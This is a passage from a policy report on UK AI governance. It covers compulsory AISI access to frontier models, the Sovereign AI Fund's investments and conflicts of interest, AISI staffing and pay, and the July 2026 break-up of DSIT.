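| EU AI Office and Commission | Yes | Yes, in the European market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | No | No | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

Britain would also have to decide which models a law covers. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has said that most of the Claude models of 2026 were trained with fewer. The European Union presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, which would include more of them. As training becomes more efficient, any fixed limit will miss more of the models that matter, so it would be better for a British law to let AISI add models based on their abilities.

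It is too early to say whether the European powers work. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks, and still did not have Mythos 5.1. ENISA lacks the AI Office's powers, so this is weak evidence about the law, but it suggests that the size of the European market was not enough to get a European agency quick access to a sensitive American model.

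### Whether compulsion would cost AISI the companies' candour

A company that volunteers a model can also share things that legislators would not think to list. Anthropic's engineers gave testers unfinished versions and data on how its filters worked. If AISI could fine Anthropic for what it found, lawyers would probably check each document first and hand over only what the law required. AISI would then have a right to the finished model but might learn less about how to make it safer.

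This is a good argument against making AISI a regulator, but a weaker one against giving it a right of access. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can legally obtain evidence from airlines and manufacturers, but its job is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and other bodies enforce the rules. Parliament could divide the work the same way, by requiring companies to give AISI access to their models and having a separate regulator deal with those that refuse. Companies could still share more than the law required, and the better ones would have reason to, since AISI's experts find flaws that could otherwise embarrass the companies later.

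The law would have to put duties on AISI as well. After the incident in July, Anthropic had a reasonable case for pausing some tests until everyone's controls improved. A company should not have to send its most dangerous model to a laboratory that cannot contain it, so a right of access would have to come with security standards and independent checks that AISI meets them.

Reynolds's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns models that never reach Britain. Parliament can attach conditions to products sold in the country, but a developer could respond by delaying their British launch by months. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so a rule about British sales would not have covered it. And if the US government forbids an American company to share a model, the company would almost certainly obey that ban over a British order to share it.

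A law would therefore have done little about the worst interruption so far, which ended through diplomacy. In the short term, a written understanding with Washington about how soon AISI receives models after the American review would help Britain more than an Act of Parliament. The case for an Act is that a company may one day refuse access for its own reasons. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, calls safeguards that depend on voluntary promises "imperfect and fragile" and says the government lacks the powers to intervene in a crisis, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*. A narrow legal duty to give AISI early access to any frontier model due for sale in Britain would reduce that danger, and would be less likely to drive companies away than a ban on releasing models without approval.

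### What evidence would settle the question

AISI could provide the most useful evidence by publishing, for each major model, the date it received access, the conditions, and whether the developer refused anything. The case for compulsion is weak if companies have agreed to nearly every request since mid-2024 and left enough time for testing. But if AISI often gets a model only a few days before launch, voluntary access is less valuable than ministers suggest.

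The AI Office's first years of enforcement will be a second test. Its powers will look worth copying if it gets models as early as AISI does and learns as much from them, without companies delaying their European launches. If it gets less from companies than AISI does, or European customers wait months for new models, Reynolds's argument will be much stronger than it is now.

A refusal unrelated to Washington would be more telling than either. If AISI found a serious flaw, and the developer launched anyway and then withheld its next model from testing, that would show that cooperation lasts only while the results are convenient. No such case is public, but many of AISI's findings are unpublished, so outsiders might not hear of one.

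## Whether government can pick AI companies well and keep them British

The Sovereign AI Fund made its first investment in April 2026 and may wait ten years to learn whether it picked good companies, whereas the AI Security Institute (AISI) can learn within days whether a model can break into a network. A venture investor usually profits only when another firm buys the start-up or its shares begin trading on a stock exchange. Until then, the best evidence is the record of older public funds.

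Profit is also only part of the test. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in May 2026 that the government would judge the fund partly on "growing and anchoring" important AI companies in Britain, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). The fund could meet this aim and still lose money, or make a large profit on a company that moves to California.

### The record of public venture capital

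*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010) studied 21,852 companies in 25 countries that first received venture capital between 2000 and 2008. It measured how much of each company's venture capital came from public sources, which included state-owned funds and private funds with state support. By the end of 2009, about 19% of the companies with some public money had a successful "exit", meaning a sale or a stock market listing, compared with 15% of those with only private money.

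The size of the public share made a large difference. Companies did best when public investors supplied less than a third of their venture money. Those that got between one third and two thirds from public investors did about as well as companies with none, and those that got more than two thirds did worse. Oddly, companies with only public money did no worse than those with only private money.

Public funds might have chosen companies that would have succeeded anyway. To allow for this, the researchers used the supply of public venture money in each country and year, which affects a company's chance of getting some but does not depend on how promising it is. The pattern remained, which is reasonable evidence that public money helped, though the researchers warn that governments also choose when and where to provide it.

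Two details matter a great deal for Britain. Companies funded mostly by public money did badly only if they raised their first money in a "hot" market, a year when a country's start-ups were raising more than usual. A small share of public money improved results only when it came from a private fund that the state supported, for example with tax credits or matching money. It made no measurable difference when the state owned the fund. Brander and colleagues suspect that state-owned funds have several aims, which makes it harder for them to work with investors who only want a profit.

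*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015), the final version of the study, found that companies with both public and private venture capital raised more in total, and that this extra money largely explained their better exits. Public funding mostly added to private funding. An earlier Canadian study, *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (Brander, Egan and Hellmann, 2008), had found signs that public money pushed out private money and that government-backed funds gave companies less useful help. The design of a scheme probably matters more than whether the state takes part.

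None of this research can show whether public money keeps companies in their home country, because it counts an exit as a success even when the buyer is foreign, as Google was when it bought DeepMind.

In *The Boulevard of Broken Dreams*, the economist Josh Lerner reaches a gloomier view from case histories. He counts dozens or even hundreds of disappointments for every public programme that worked. Some governments were incompetent. In the early 1960s, an American agency hurriedly licensed and funded hundreds of investment firms with inept or crooked managers. Other governments let insiders capture the money. Norway spent oil revenue on badly planned businesses started by relatives of politicians and officials.

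But Lerner does not think governments should stay out. Public money helped to start almost every large venture capital market, including Silicon Valley's. Many of the failures were predictable because they repeated the same mistakes: governments gave up after a few years, backed industries that no private investor wanted, or set up funds too small to matter or so large that they swamped private ones.

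### Britain's earlier investments

Lerner's British example is Celltech, a biotechnology company that the state helped to found in 1980 and gave exclusive rights to publicly funded discoveries. Lerner says its managers were "manifestly incapable" of using these resources. That was a fair complaint in the 1980s, but Celltech later became one of Britain's largest biotechnology companies, and the Belgian firm UCB bought it in 2004 for about £1.5 billion. Someone judging the investment after ten years would have called it a failure, but after 24 years it was a commercial success, though the company now belonged to a foreign firm.

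The British Business Bank set up British Patient Capital in 2018 with £2.5 billion to invest over ten years. British Patient Capital mostly invests in private venture funds and lets their managers choose the companies, which is close to the design that did well in the international study. Its reported gains rose sharply in the 2021 boom and shrank when valuations fell the following year, so a few years of paper profits are weak evidence of whether a fund has chosen well.

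The Future Fund, a pandemic scheme, lent £1.14 billion to 1,190 companies without trying to choose among applicants. Any eligible company could apply if private investors put in at least as much as the state, a condition that protects the state only if those investors have chosen carefully. The loans could turn into shares, and the state came to own part of a football club this way. More than a hundred of the companies had failed by the end of 2023. The scheme provided money quickly in an emergency, but the strongest companies had less reason to apply because they could raise money on better terms elsewhere.

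OneWeb, by contrast, was a large bet on one company. In 2020 the government paid about £400 million for a stake in the bankrupt satellite operator, after the department's senior official warned that the whole sum could be lost and asked the minister for a written order. OneWeb recovered, finished its network and merged with the French operator Eutelsat in 2023. By the end of 2024, the state's holding of about 11% in the combined company was worth less than half what it had paid. But the government also kept a "special share" in OneWeb, which gives it more influence over the company than its ordinary shares do. The special share gives the government security controls over the network and British industry priority for some of the work.

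The National Security Strategic Investment Fund, the Sovereign AI Fund's partner in the Agon deal, has invested since 2018, usually in small amounts and alongside private investors. It has an advantage over most public funds because the security agencies and armed forces can tell it what they need and may become customers. But it does not always keep companies British. It invested in Oxford Ionics, a quantum computing company, in 2025. Within months the American firm IonQ had agreed to buy the company for about $1.1 billion, and ministers let the sale go ahead.

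### How the Sovereign AI Fund compares

| Feature | What the record suggests | The Sovereign AI Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Small public share beside private investors | Better results, especially below a third | Yes |
| Who owns the fund | No measurable gain from small stakes by state-owned funds | The state |
| State of the market | Public investors should not dominate in a boom | A boom, but its shares are small |
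| Patience | Many schemes end too early | Unknown |
| Size | Neither too small to matter nor large enough to swamp private funds | Small for later rounds |
| Private interest in the field | Needed | Very strong |

On this evidence, the fund's main weakness is state ownership. It invests through British Technology Investments, a government-owned company, rather than through private managers, as British Patient Capital mostly does. The government has tried to get the benefits of a private fund by hiring venture capitalists, paying the same price as private investors and leaving most decisions to an investment committee. These are sensible measures, but the fund still has several aims, and sooner or later a company will do well on some of them and badly on others. Michael Gaffney, the fund's spokesperson, told EMEA Finance that staff assess technical merit, commercial potential and relevance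 to British priorities, and that the fund will make a return for the Treasury.

Koopman (2026) reported in *Nscale and ElevenLabs power £41bn AI boom as Britain cements unicorn crown* that the value of Britain's AI sector more than tripled in a year, and that its leading start-ups were worth a combined £41 billion by June 2026. In the international study, small public stakes did well in booms too. But a fund that pays boom prices can choose good companies and still lose money, as British Patient Capital's changing valuations suggest.

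### Conflicts of interest

A fund that wants experienced investors has to hire people who already have investments. James Wise, the chair, is still a partner at Balderton, which invested in Fractile alongside the fund. He joined the firm in 2013 and has led investments there, particularly in AI, according to Responsible AI UK's *James Wise*.

Suzanne Ashman, the managing partner, has a more direct connection to some of the fund's companies. She previously spent a decade in venture capital, including as a partner at LocalGlobe and Latitude, two funds run by the investment group Phoenix Court. On 4 December 2026, *Revealed* (Williamson, 2026) reported that Ashman stood to profit from three companies the fund had invested in. The business department had accidentally sent her declaration of interests to The Nerve, the publication Williamson writes for, with its reply to a freedom of information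 request. It later asked The Nerve to delete the declaration.

One of the three interests is a personal investment. The other two come from "carried interest", the share of a venture fund's profits that goes to its managers. If a fund puts £5 million into a start-up and later sells its shares for £105 million, the managers receive £20 million of the £100 million profit at the common rate of 20%. Ashman's declaration, dated 10 November, lists carried interest in 17 investment vehicles. Williamson matched three of them to company filings by CuspAI and OLIX. Phoenix Court first backed both companies in 2024. It backed them again in the summer of 2026, after Ashman had started her new job in May, in the same funding rounds as the Sovereign AI Fund.

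The government says that Ashman does not take part in such decisions. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) says that she is "recused from decisions which may cross with any real or perceived conflicts", and that the department's most senior official agreed the arrangements. It also says that she won the job in a five-stage competition with more than 60 candidates, and that ministers had no part in it. The point about ministers addresses a suspicion that arose because she is Tony Blair's daughter-in-law. But the declaration does not name any of her holdings, so readers could not have known from it that it applied to CuspAI or OLIX.

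Having an interest is not evidence of wrongdoing, and if the fund followed its rule, other people decided on both investments. Recusal is normal in venture capital, but it is harder to apply to the managing partner than to a junior investor. She chairs the investment committee, as Narayan told Parliament in another answer recorded by Parallel Parliament, and she is responsible for the fund's whole investment strategy, according to the job description in Sovereign AI's *Managing Partner*. A decision to put more money into chips could help OLIX even if it wasn't specifically about the company.

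OLIX and Fractile also compete, so anyone who gains if OLIX does well has an indirect interest in whether the state backs Fractile. A strict rule would therefore keep Ashman out of decisions on Fractile too. Wise's firm owns part of Fractile. When the Cabinet Office announced the fund's investment in Fractile, it quoted the fund's investment partner, Joséphine Kant, which is consistent with Ashman and Wise having stood aside but does not prove it. A parliamentarian had asked in May what part the fund's chair would play in approving investments. Narayan described the committee and the boards in reply but did not mention the chair.

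The government could easily settle most of these doubts. It had Ian Hogarth sell his holdings and later published a list of his outside roles and business interests. It could publish similar lists for the fund's leaders and, with each new investment, name the people who stood aside from the decision. That would reveal little of commercial value, because company filings already show who many of the investors are.

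### What a small public share adds to a full round

CuspAI, Fractile and Ineffable Intelligence all had plenty of private backers. Ineffable's first funding round raised $1.1 billion, according to the law firm Ashurst, which advised the fund on it. The amounts the state invested are secret, but at the fund's usual ceiling of £10 million, it would have supplied about 1% of Ineffable's round, 2% of Fractile's and 3% of CuspAI's.

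The research on mixed funding gives little reason to expect much from 1% or 2%. The benefit in the 2015 version came largely from the extra money companies raised, and the state adds no extra money to a round that private investors would have filled anyway.

The fund might still help such a company in other ways. A public endorsement could reassure a hospital or government department considering its product. The state also gets to know the managers, which could help if they later consider leaving Britain. Quick visas and computing time may be worth more to the company than the investment. But the fund could offer most of this without buying shares, as it already does for companies that receive only computing time.

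Small stakes also limit what the public can gain. Fractile would have to be worth £320 billion for a 0.2% holding to earn back the £640 million that the Cabinet Office's figure implies for the fund, even if the state's share never shrank. For a 3% holding in Agon, the company would have to be worth about £21 billion. Venture funds usually depend on one or two very large successes to pay for their many failures, so a fund that invests late and in small amounts in its most promising companies may earn little even if it chooses them well.

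The fund would do more good if it looked for early funding rounds that private investors have only partly filled, even though these would bring less publicity than investing in a company worth £5 billion.

### Why DeepMind and Graphcore ended up in foreign hands

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind had few staff and almost no revenue, and its early investors were mostly foreign, including Founders Fund, an American firm that also helped to lead Fractile's latest funding round. DeepMind wanted far more computing power and money than British investors were offering, and Google supplied both for years before DeepMind had much to sell. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and that year its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt.

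If a British fund had put £10 million into DeepMind in 2013, it could not have replaced Google's support. It would have made a good profit when Google bought the company, and the profits from DeepMind's later work would still have gone to Google's shareholders. Yet the laboratory stayed in London, where Demis Hassabis wanted it to be, and its former staff have started several British companies, including Ineffable, which David Silver leads. DeepMind still counts as British under the Sovereign AI Fund's test, which is based on founders, leadership and staff.

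Graphcore, which designed AI chips in Bristol, failed for lack of customers rather than early capital. It had raised about $700 million and was valued at $2.8 billion at the end of 2020. But most developers had built their software around Nvidia's chips, so in 2022 Graphcore had revenue of $2.7 million and lost about $205 million. In 2023 its chief executive, Nigel Toon, urged the government to spend part of its supercomputer budget on British chips. The government chose Nvidia chips for Isambard-AI, and SoftBank of Japan bought Graphcore in July 2024, reportedly for about $600 million.

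Researchers needed machines that ran ordinary AI software, so the choice of Nvidia was defensible. But an order can be worth more to a young chip company than an investment. A tenth of Isambard-AI's processors, at about £25,000 each, would have cost some £14 million, several times Graphcore's sales for 2022. Fractile and OLIX may soon need orders too, and the government's £100 million procurement scheme is too small to provide many.

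SoftBank kept Graphcore's headquarters in Bristol and put in new money. In 2025 Graphcore said it would spend up to £1 billion in India over ten years and create 500 jobs there. It may be growing in Britain as well, but SoftBank, its owner in Tokyo, now decides how to divide the work between the two countries.

AI companies can also leave Britain without being bought. IT Pro reports that a third of AI start-up leaders were actively considering moving their headquarters out of the country because of a shortage of capital and talent. Lerner notes that skilled international investors made the critical early investments in most of the new centres for start-ups, which weakens the case for keeping foreign investors out. British companies probably need American money to grow, and that money makes a later American sale or listing more likely.

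### What the fund can do if a company wants to leave

British company law gives a small shareholder few ways to stop a company moving abroad. The most important decisions, such as changing a company's constitution, need 75% of the votes, so an investor with more than 25% can block them. A shareholder with 5% can usually force a general meeting. A state holding of 0.2%, or even 3%, is too small for either. The state can go to court if the majority treats it unfairly, but selling the company to a foreign buyer at a good price is not unfair if every shareholder gets the same price.

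Start-up investors usually also agree to a "drag-along" clause. If a large enough majority accepts an offer for the company, the clause forces everyone else to sell on the same terms, so one small investor cannot hold up the deal. A fund that invests on ordinary private terms would normally accept such a clause.

A company can also leave Britain without being sold. It might create an American parent company above the British one, and the fund would then normally swap its shares for shares in the parent. Or it might stay registered in Britain but hire all its new researchers in California, which needs no shareholder vote. In either case the state would still own shares and could profit from them, but it would have lost the jobs and expertise that were its reason for investing.

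The fund has to negotiate for any stronger rights. It could ask for a veto on moving the headquarters or selling key patents, or for a right to sell its shares back if the company leaves. Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing*, published after the launch, says that other national funds often ask companies to keep their research in the country, but that it was not yet clear what the Sovereign AI Fund would require. OneWeb's special share shows that a government can keep particular powers after its ordinary holding has shrunk, but the state could set terms there because it was rescuing the company from bankruptcy. Fractile had half a billion pounds on offer from others and could have turned the fund away. Strict conditions would therefore bind mainly the companies with the fewest other offers.

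The fund says publicly that the companies it supports must pass its checks and obey the law. Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* records a parliamentarian's complaint in June 2026 that the fund's representatives would not say whether they would support companies that copy British creative work overseas without a licence. If the fund's condition covers only what companies do in Britain, it gives them a reason to train their models elsewhere, which could work against keeping AI development in the country.

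The fund does more to attract companies than to keep them. Mishcon de Reya's *Sovereign AI Fund* describes the fund's offer to pay the legal costs of becoming a British company as a meaningful incentive for firms founded abroad. Visas, computing time and the chance of a public contract also give companies reasons to stay, even if the fund owns no stake in them.

### What ministers can block under the 2021 Act

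Ministers have a much stronger power outside the fund. The National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, lets them block a purchase, attach conditions to it or undo it afterwards. Southgate's *Investing in AI companies* explains that investors must notify the government before they buy large enough holdings in companies that do certain sensitive work, including developing some kinds of AI. The duty generally begins when an investor's share rises above 25%. If the investor does not notify, the purchase has no legal effect. Ministers can also examine smaller deals that give a buyer real influence, and purchases of assets such as patents.

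The Act did not exist when Google bought DeepMind. Even if it had, the deal might not have required notification, because the compulsory rules for AI were first written around uses such as tracking people, advanced robotics and cybersecurity, and DeepMind was then best known for a program that learned to play Atari games. Ministers could still have called the deal in for review, but they would have needed a national security reason to stop it, and the loss of future profits or a head office is not enough.

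The power is narrow, as ministers' best-known intervention shows. In November 2022 they ordered Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip factory. This removed an owner that ministers distrusted but did not make the factory British, because it then went to Vishay, an American company. The Act was also in force and covered computing hardware when SoftBank bought Graphcore, and that sale went through.

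The Act also does little about gradual changes in ownership. If five American funds each buy 15% of a British company, together they own three quarters of it, though none has crossed the 25% threshold. Ministers could still review a purchase that gave the buyer real influence, but they would struggle to describe ordinary venture investment from an ally as a threat. The Act is a real safeguard for a company such as Agon, whose software may help to train British weapons, but that protection does not depend on the state owning shares.

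### How to judge the fund in 2031 and 2036

The government has said what it wants from the fund but has published few ways to measure progress. A UK Parliament document lists points on which DSIT, which was then responsible for the fund, was to give a committee more detail. These include a definition of sovereign AI capability, how to track it, and how to measure the private investment linked to public spending on AI. Without a definition, ministers could call almost any result a success.

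| Aim | By 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing well | Companies have paying customers and have raised more private money than similar ones the fund turned down | Cash returned from sales and listings exceeds the public money invested |
| Adding to private money | A good share of rounds would have been smaller or later without the fund | More British investors can lead rounds of £100 million or more |
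| Keeping companies British | Most research staff and senior managers are still in Britain | The successful companies still make their main decisions in Britain, whoever owns them |
| Bargaining power | At least one company sells something that foreign customers find hard to replace | Britain has used that position, or foreign governments plainly take account of it |
| Fair dealing | The fund has published its leaders' interests, recusals and the size of its stakes | An outside audit has checked them against the companies' results |

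The comparison with rejected companies is the most useful of these, and the fund has to prepare for it now. If its staff score every applicant, they could keep the scores and follow the companies that narrowly missed out. Those companies should resemble the ones that narrowly got in, so a large gap between the two groups after five years would probably be due to the fund. A list of successful investments would not show the fund's effect, because most of them had strong private backers from the start.

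Even with good records, the answer may stay uncertain. If the fund made 64 investments of £10 million, about 10 would have successful exits at the 15.3% rate that the international study found for privately funded companies. About 12 would at the 18.9% rate for companies with some public money. Luck alone would often move the total by three in either direction, so nobody could tell from the number of exits whether the fund had helped.

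The fund's returns will be even more uneven, since one company as successful as DeepMind could pay for everything else. Its record at keeping companies in Britain should be easier to judge, because by 2031 anyone will be able to count the researchers who still work in Bristol.

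## Whether expert bodies can recruit, last and stay independent inside government

Expert bodies inside government are useful only while they can keep their experts and report unwelcome findings. The Sovereign AI Fund may need ten years to show results, but three months after its launch the government abolished the department that had launched it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is already working under its third prime minister and competes for staff with companies that pay several times as much.

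### How AISI hires specialists

Government departments must normally fill jobs through fair and open competition, which often takes months. AI companies usually take a week from application to first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 AISI asked the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, for help. The law lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. DSIT, AISI's department at the time, argued that the team had to start work quickly and that the rest of government lacked people with the right skills.

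The Commission and AISI then tried "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people within agreed limits without making a separate case for each. The limits covered the type of role and the selection process, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, allowed DSIT more exemptions and has since extended the method to other organisations. It also publishes the most senior appointments.

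However, these jobs can be temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) records a 24-month appointment for AISI's head of testing, which would end around April 2027. The number of staff on similar terms is not public, but if half of AISI's 100 or so technical staff were on them and left when they ended, AISI would have to replace about 25 people a year.

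### Pay, computing power and access

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a base salary plus a "technical allowance", because the base alone would attract few specialists. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, gives the full pay scale.

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £37,150 | £27,850–£37,850 |
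| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £44,195 | £40,805–£50,805 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £58,040 | £46,960–£56,960 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £71,525 | £53,475–£63,475 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £71,525 | £73,475 |

AISI also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension. At level 7 that is about £20,700 a year, half of what it would be if the percentage also applied to the allowance.

The Star reported that many AISI staff had turned down "multimillion-dollar" packages at AI companies. Even a $2 million package (about £1.5 million) is ten times AISI's top technical salary, though the yearly gap is smaller because such packages usually include shares that employees earn over several years. Base salaries are a fairer comparison. In 2025 Anthropic advertised some research jobs in San Francisco at $315,000 to $560,000 a year (about £233,000 to £415,000) before shares, still far more than AISI pays.

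AISI partly makes up for this by offering work that companies cannot. Its staff have ample computing power, use several companies' models before release, and have no product to sell. The team in the advertisement can also compare the written reasoning of models from rival laboratories, which the laboratories would be unlikely to show each other. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads attacks on models' safeguards, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard. Some of his colleagues call their time there a "tour of duty". Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that AISI has been good at bringing top technical people into government, and call its technical staff "its most critical asset".

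Security vetting also hinders recruits from abroad. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. But security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. Not every job needs clearance, but someone who has just moved to Britain may have to wait years to work with the secret knowledge that private testers lack.

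### How long people stay

AISI does not publish a staff turnover rate, so the best evidence is turnover in its senior posts. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of its founders, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years in government, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). *AISI Team*, which dates from after the institute was renamed in February 2025, lists five leaders: Oliver Ilott as director, Jade Leung as chief technology officer, and Chris Summerfield, Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal as research directors. By the end of September 2026 Ilott and Leung had left those posts, and the careers page now describes Irving and Gal as "former" leaders.

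Not all of these changes were a loss to the state. Ilott, AISI's founding director, became the senior official responsible for AI at DSIT in August 2025. His brief included AISI, which gave it a superior who understood its work. Such moves are normal in a government career. The AI Security Institute's June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, offered £100,000 to £162,500 for the top job and asked for at least three years in post, though this was not binding on either side.

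### People who move between government and the companies

AISI needs people who have worked at AI companies, because much of what it has to understand is unpublished. These people know which questions to ask a developer and can tell when an answer is incomplete. Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining, as he explains in *Why I joined AISI*. Leung was governance lead at OpenAI, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025).

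The same movement could weaken AISI's independence. A specialist on a two-year contract has to think about the next job from the start, and the most likely employers are the companies whose models AISI tests. A tester might write a more lenient report about a future employer, or take knowledge of secret tests to a company that could then train its models to pass them. There is no public evidence that either has happened at AISI, but much of its work is secret, so outsiders would struggle to notice.

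When Ian Hogarth joined AISI as chair, he sold his shares in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, a choice he called "expensive". The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 there was talk of a $900 billion valuation. His shares could have become worth up to 225 times as much, before allowing for dilution by new investors.

Matt Clifford planned to keep chairing ARIA after taking a job at Anthropic. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to ministers that this created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it, and what would stop commercially valuable information from ARIA reaching Anthropic. Clifford had resigned by 7 September. According to the headline of *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), the safeguards had lasted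 five days. Ministers and ARIA could have seen the problem without a parliamentary committee, since ARIA funds research on AI hardware that Anthropic might want to use.

Stricter rules on later jobs would reduce the risk but make recruitment harder. Someone with a £400,000 offer would lose £200,000, more than a year's pay at AISI, if the government imposed a six-month wait. On 17 November the Civil Service Commission published a review, which ministers had requested, of the rules on jobs after government for senior civil servants, diplomats and special advisers. For AISI's specialists, a narrower rule would probably do less harm to hiring. It could require staff to stop working on a company's models as soon as they begin to discuss a job there. AISI could also publish how many of its leavers join AI companies.

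The public bodies also share staff. Konstantin Sietzy, an AISI deputy director, helped to create the Sovereign AI Fund before taking charge of a research unit that tests frontier models, according to AIDAQ's *Konstantin Sietzy*. This spreads scarce experience around government, but losing a few people could hurt more than one body.

### What Burnham did with DSIT

Andy Burnham broke up DSIT in his first days as Prime Minister in July 2026. Rishi Sunak had created it in early 2023 to give science and technology their own department. The table combines the Cabinet Office's fact sheet of 22 July with what ministers said later.

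| New home | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office and the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | AI strategy, AISI, use of AI across the civil service, the AI Taskforce |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST) | Science and innovation, UK Research and Innovation, AI investment and infrastructure, chips, quantum technology, robotics, the Sovereign AI Fund |
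| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Government Digital Service, Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, cyber security, digital skills, broadband, online safety |
| Prime Minister's office and Treasury together | AI Economics Institute |

The AI Taskforce, a new body at the centre of government, is meant to drive the government's overall AI strategy. Its chair is Patrick Vallance, who helped set up the Vaccine Taskforce in 2020 when he was the government's chief scientific adviser. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attends Cabinet and works in both the Prime Minister's office and DBIST (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

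The fact sheet did not mention the Sovereign AI Fund. But Ruth Anderson, a government minister in the Lords, told peers that the Sovereign AI Unit was moving to DBIST, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, so the fund belongs to DBIST. The Cabinet Office publishes many of the fund's announcements, probably because Narayan speaks for the fund and has a post in both departments.

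### Arguments for and against the break-up

The government argued that AI now affects every area of policy and should not sit in a specialist department. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, said that combining research with business and trade would help turn British inventions into products, according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*. A larger department may also win more funding. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* describes the hope that a powerful minister would give science "more clout in budget battles".

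DSIT also had faults, including low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress, according to Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government (cited in Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*).

The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, nonetheless called the break-up "a mistake". In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop argued that the department had only just recovered from the disruption of being created. A reorganisation can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new computer systems, equal pay for merged teams and lost working time. At £200 million, it would cost more than three years of AISI's original budget. Dunlop also pointed out that neither of Narayan's departments runs the Government Digital Service, which the government would need to spread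 AI through public services.

Other critics worried mainly about delay. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, told the Lords that such reorganisations take 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models". Before Burnham confirmed the change, the trade bodies techUK and Startup Coalition warned that it would slow the work of AISI and the fund. Onwurah feared that the departments taking over DSIT's work might lack the capacity to give it enough attention (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*).

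By September the work was still unfinished. In a letter to Onwurah's committee, Reynolds, Louise Haigh and Lisa Nandy acknowledged that a "small number of policy areas" had no department and that some staff did not know where they would work. Some corporate functions were also unsettled, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026), and the government expected to finish by the end of the month. That would have been about ten weeks after the break-up, much less than Tarassenko's 12 months. But more work will remain once every job is allocated. Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the Government Digital Service, pointed out how widely the new structure divides AI policy, and people outside government now have to deal with several departments instead of one.

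The effect on the two bodies is hard to measure. The fund announced five investments between its launch and 30 July, then none until 5 November. This fits the trade bodies' warning, but a 14-week gap that began in summer could also be chance, and the fund opened its procurement scheme during that time. AISI's main interruption that autumn came from Washington, and by November it was testing unreleased models again. Work on its hardest cyber range continued through the reorganisation. So the move seems to have done AISI little immediate damage, though it is too early to say whether being closer to the Prime Minister will help.

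### AISI's new leaders

AISI and its department changed leaders at the same time. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, took over from Ilott as interim director in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026 he returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete became director, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported. De Zoete is the third person to run the institute in three years.

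De Zoete has worked for both main parties in government. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reports that he was an adviser to the Conservative minister Michael Gove and digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to leave the European Union. As Sunak's AI adviser he led the work to set up AISI, and in March 2026 he became a part-time adviser to Labour's DSIT. His appointment by a Labour government suggests that support for AISI crosses party lines. According to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, he has also invested in over a hundred start-ups. AISI could address any possible conflict of interest by publishing which of them work in AI and whether he still holds the shares.

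Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, is a career civil servant. According to his official biography, he had worked at AISI since it was a taskforce, although UKTN reported that he would be joining it. He had most recently led its technical research and evaluation teams. His appointment gave AISI some continuity when much of its senior team was changing.

Leung left her full-time posts as AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser at the end of September, for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she would become AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Her two previous posts had given AISI a direct route to the Prime Minister. The government said it would appoint a new adviser in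 due course, but that person may have no connection to AISI.

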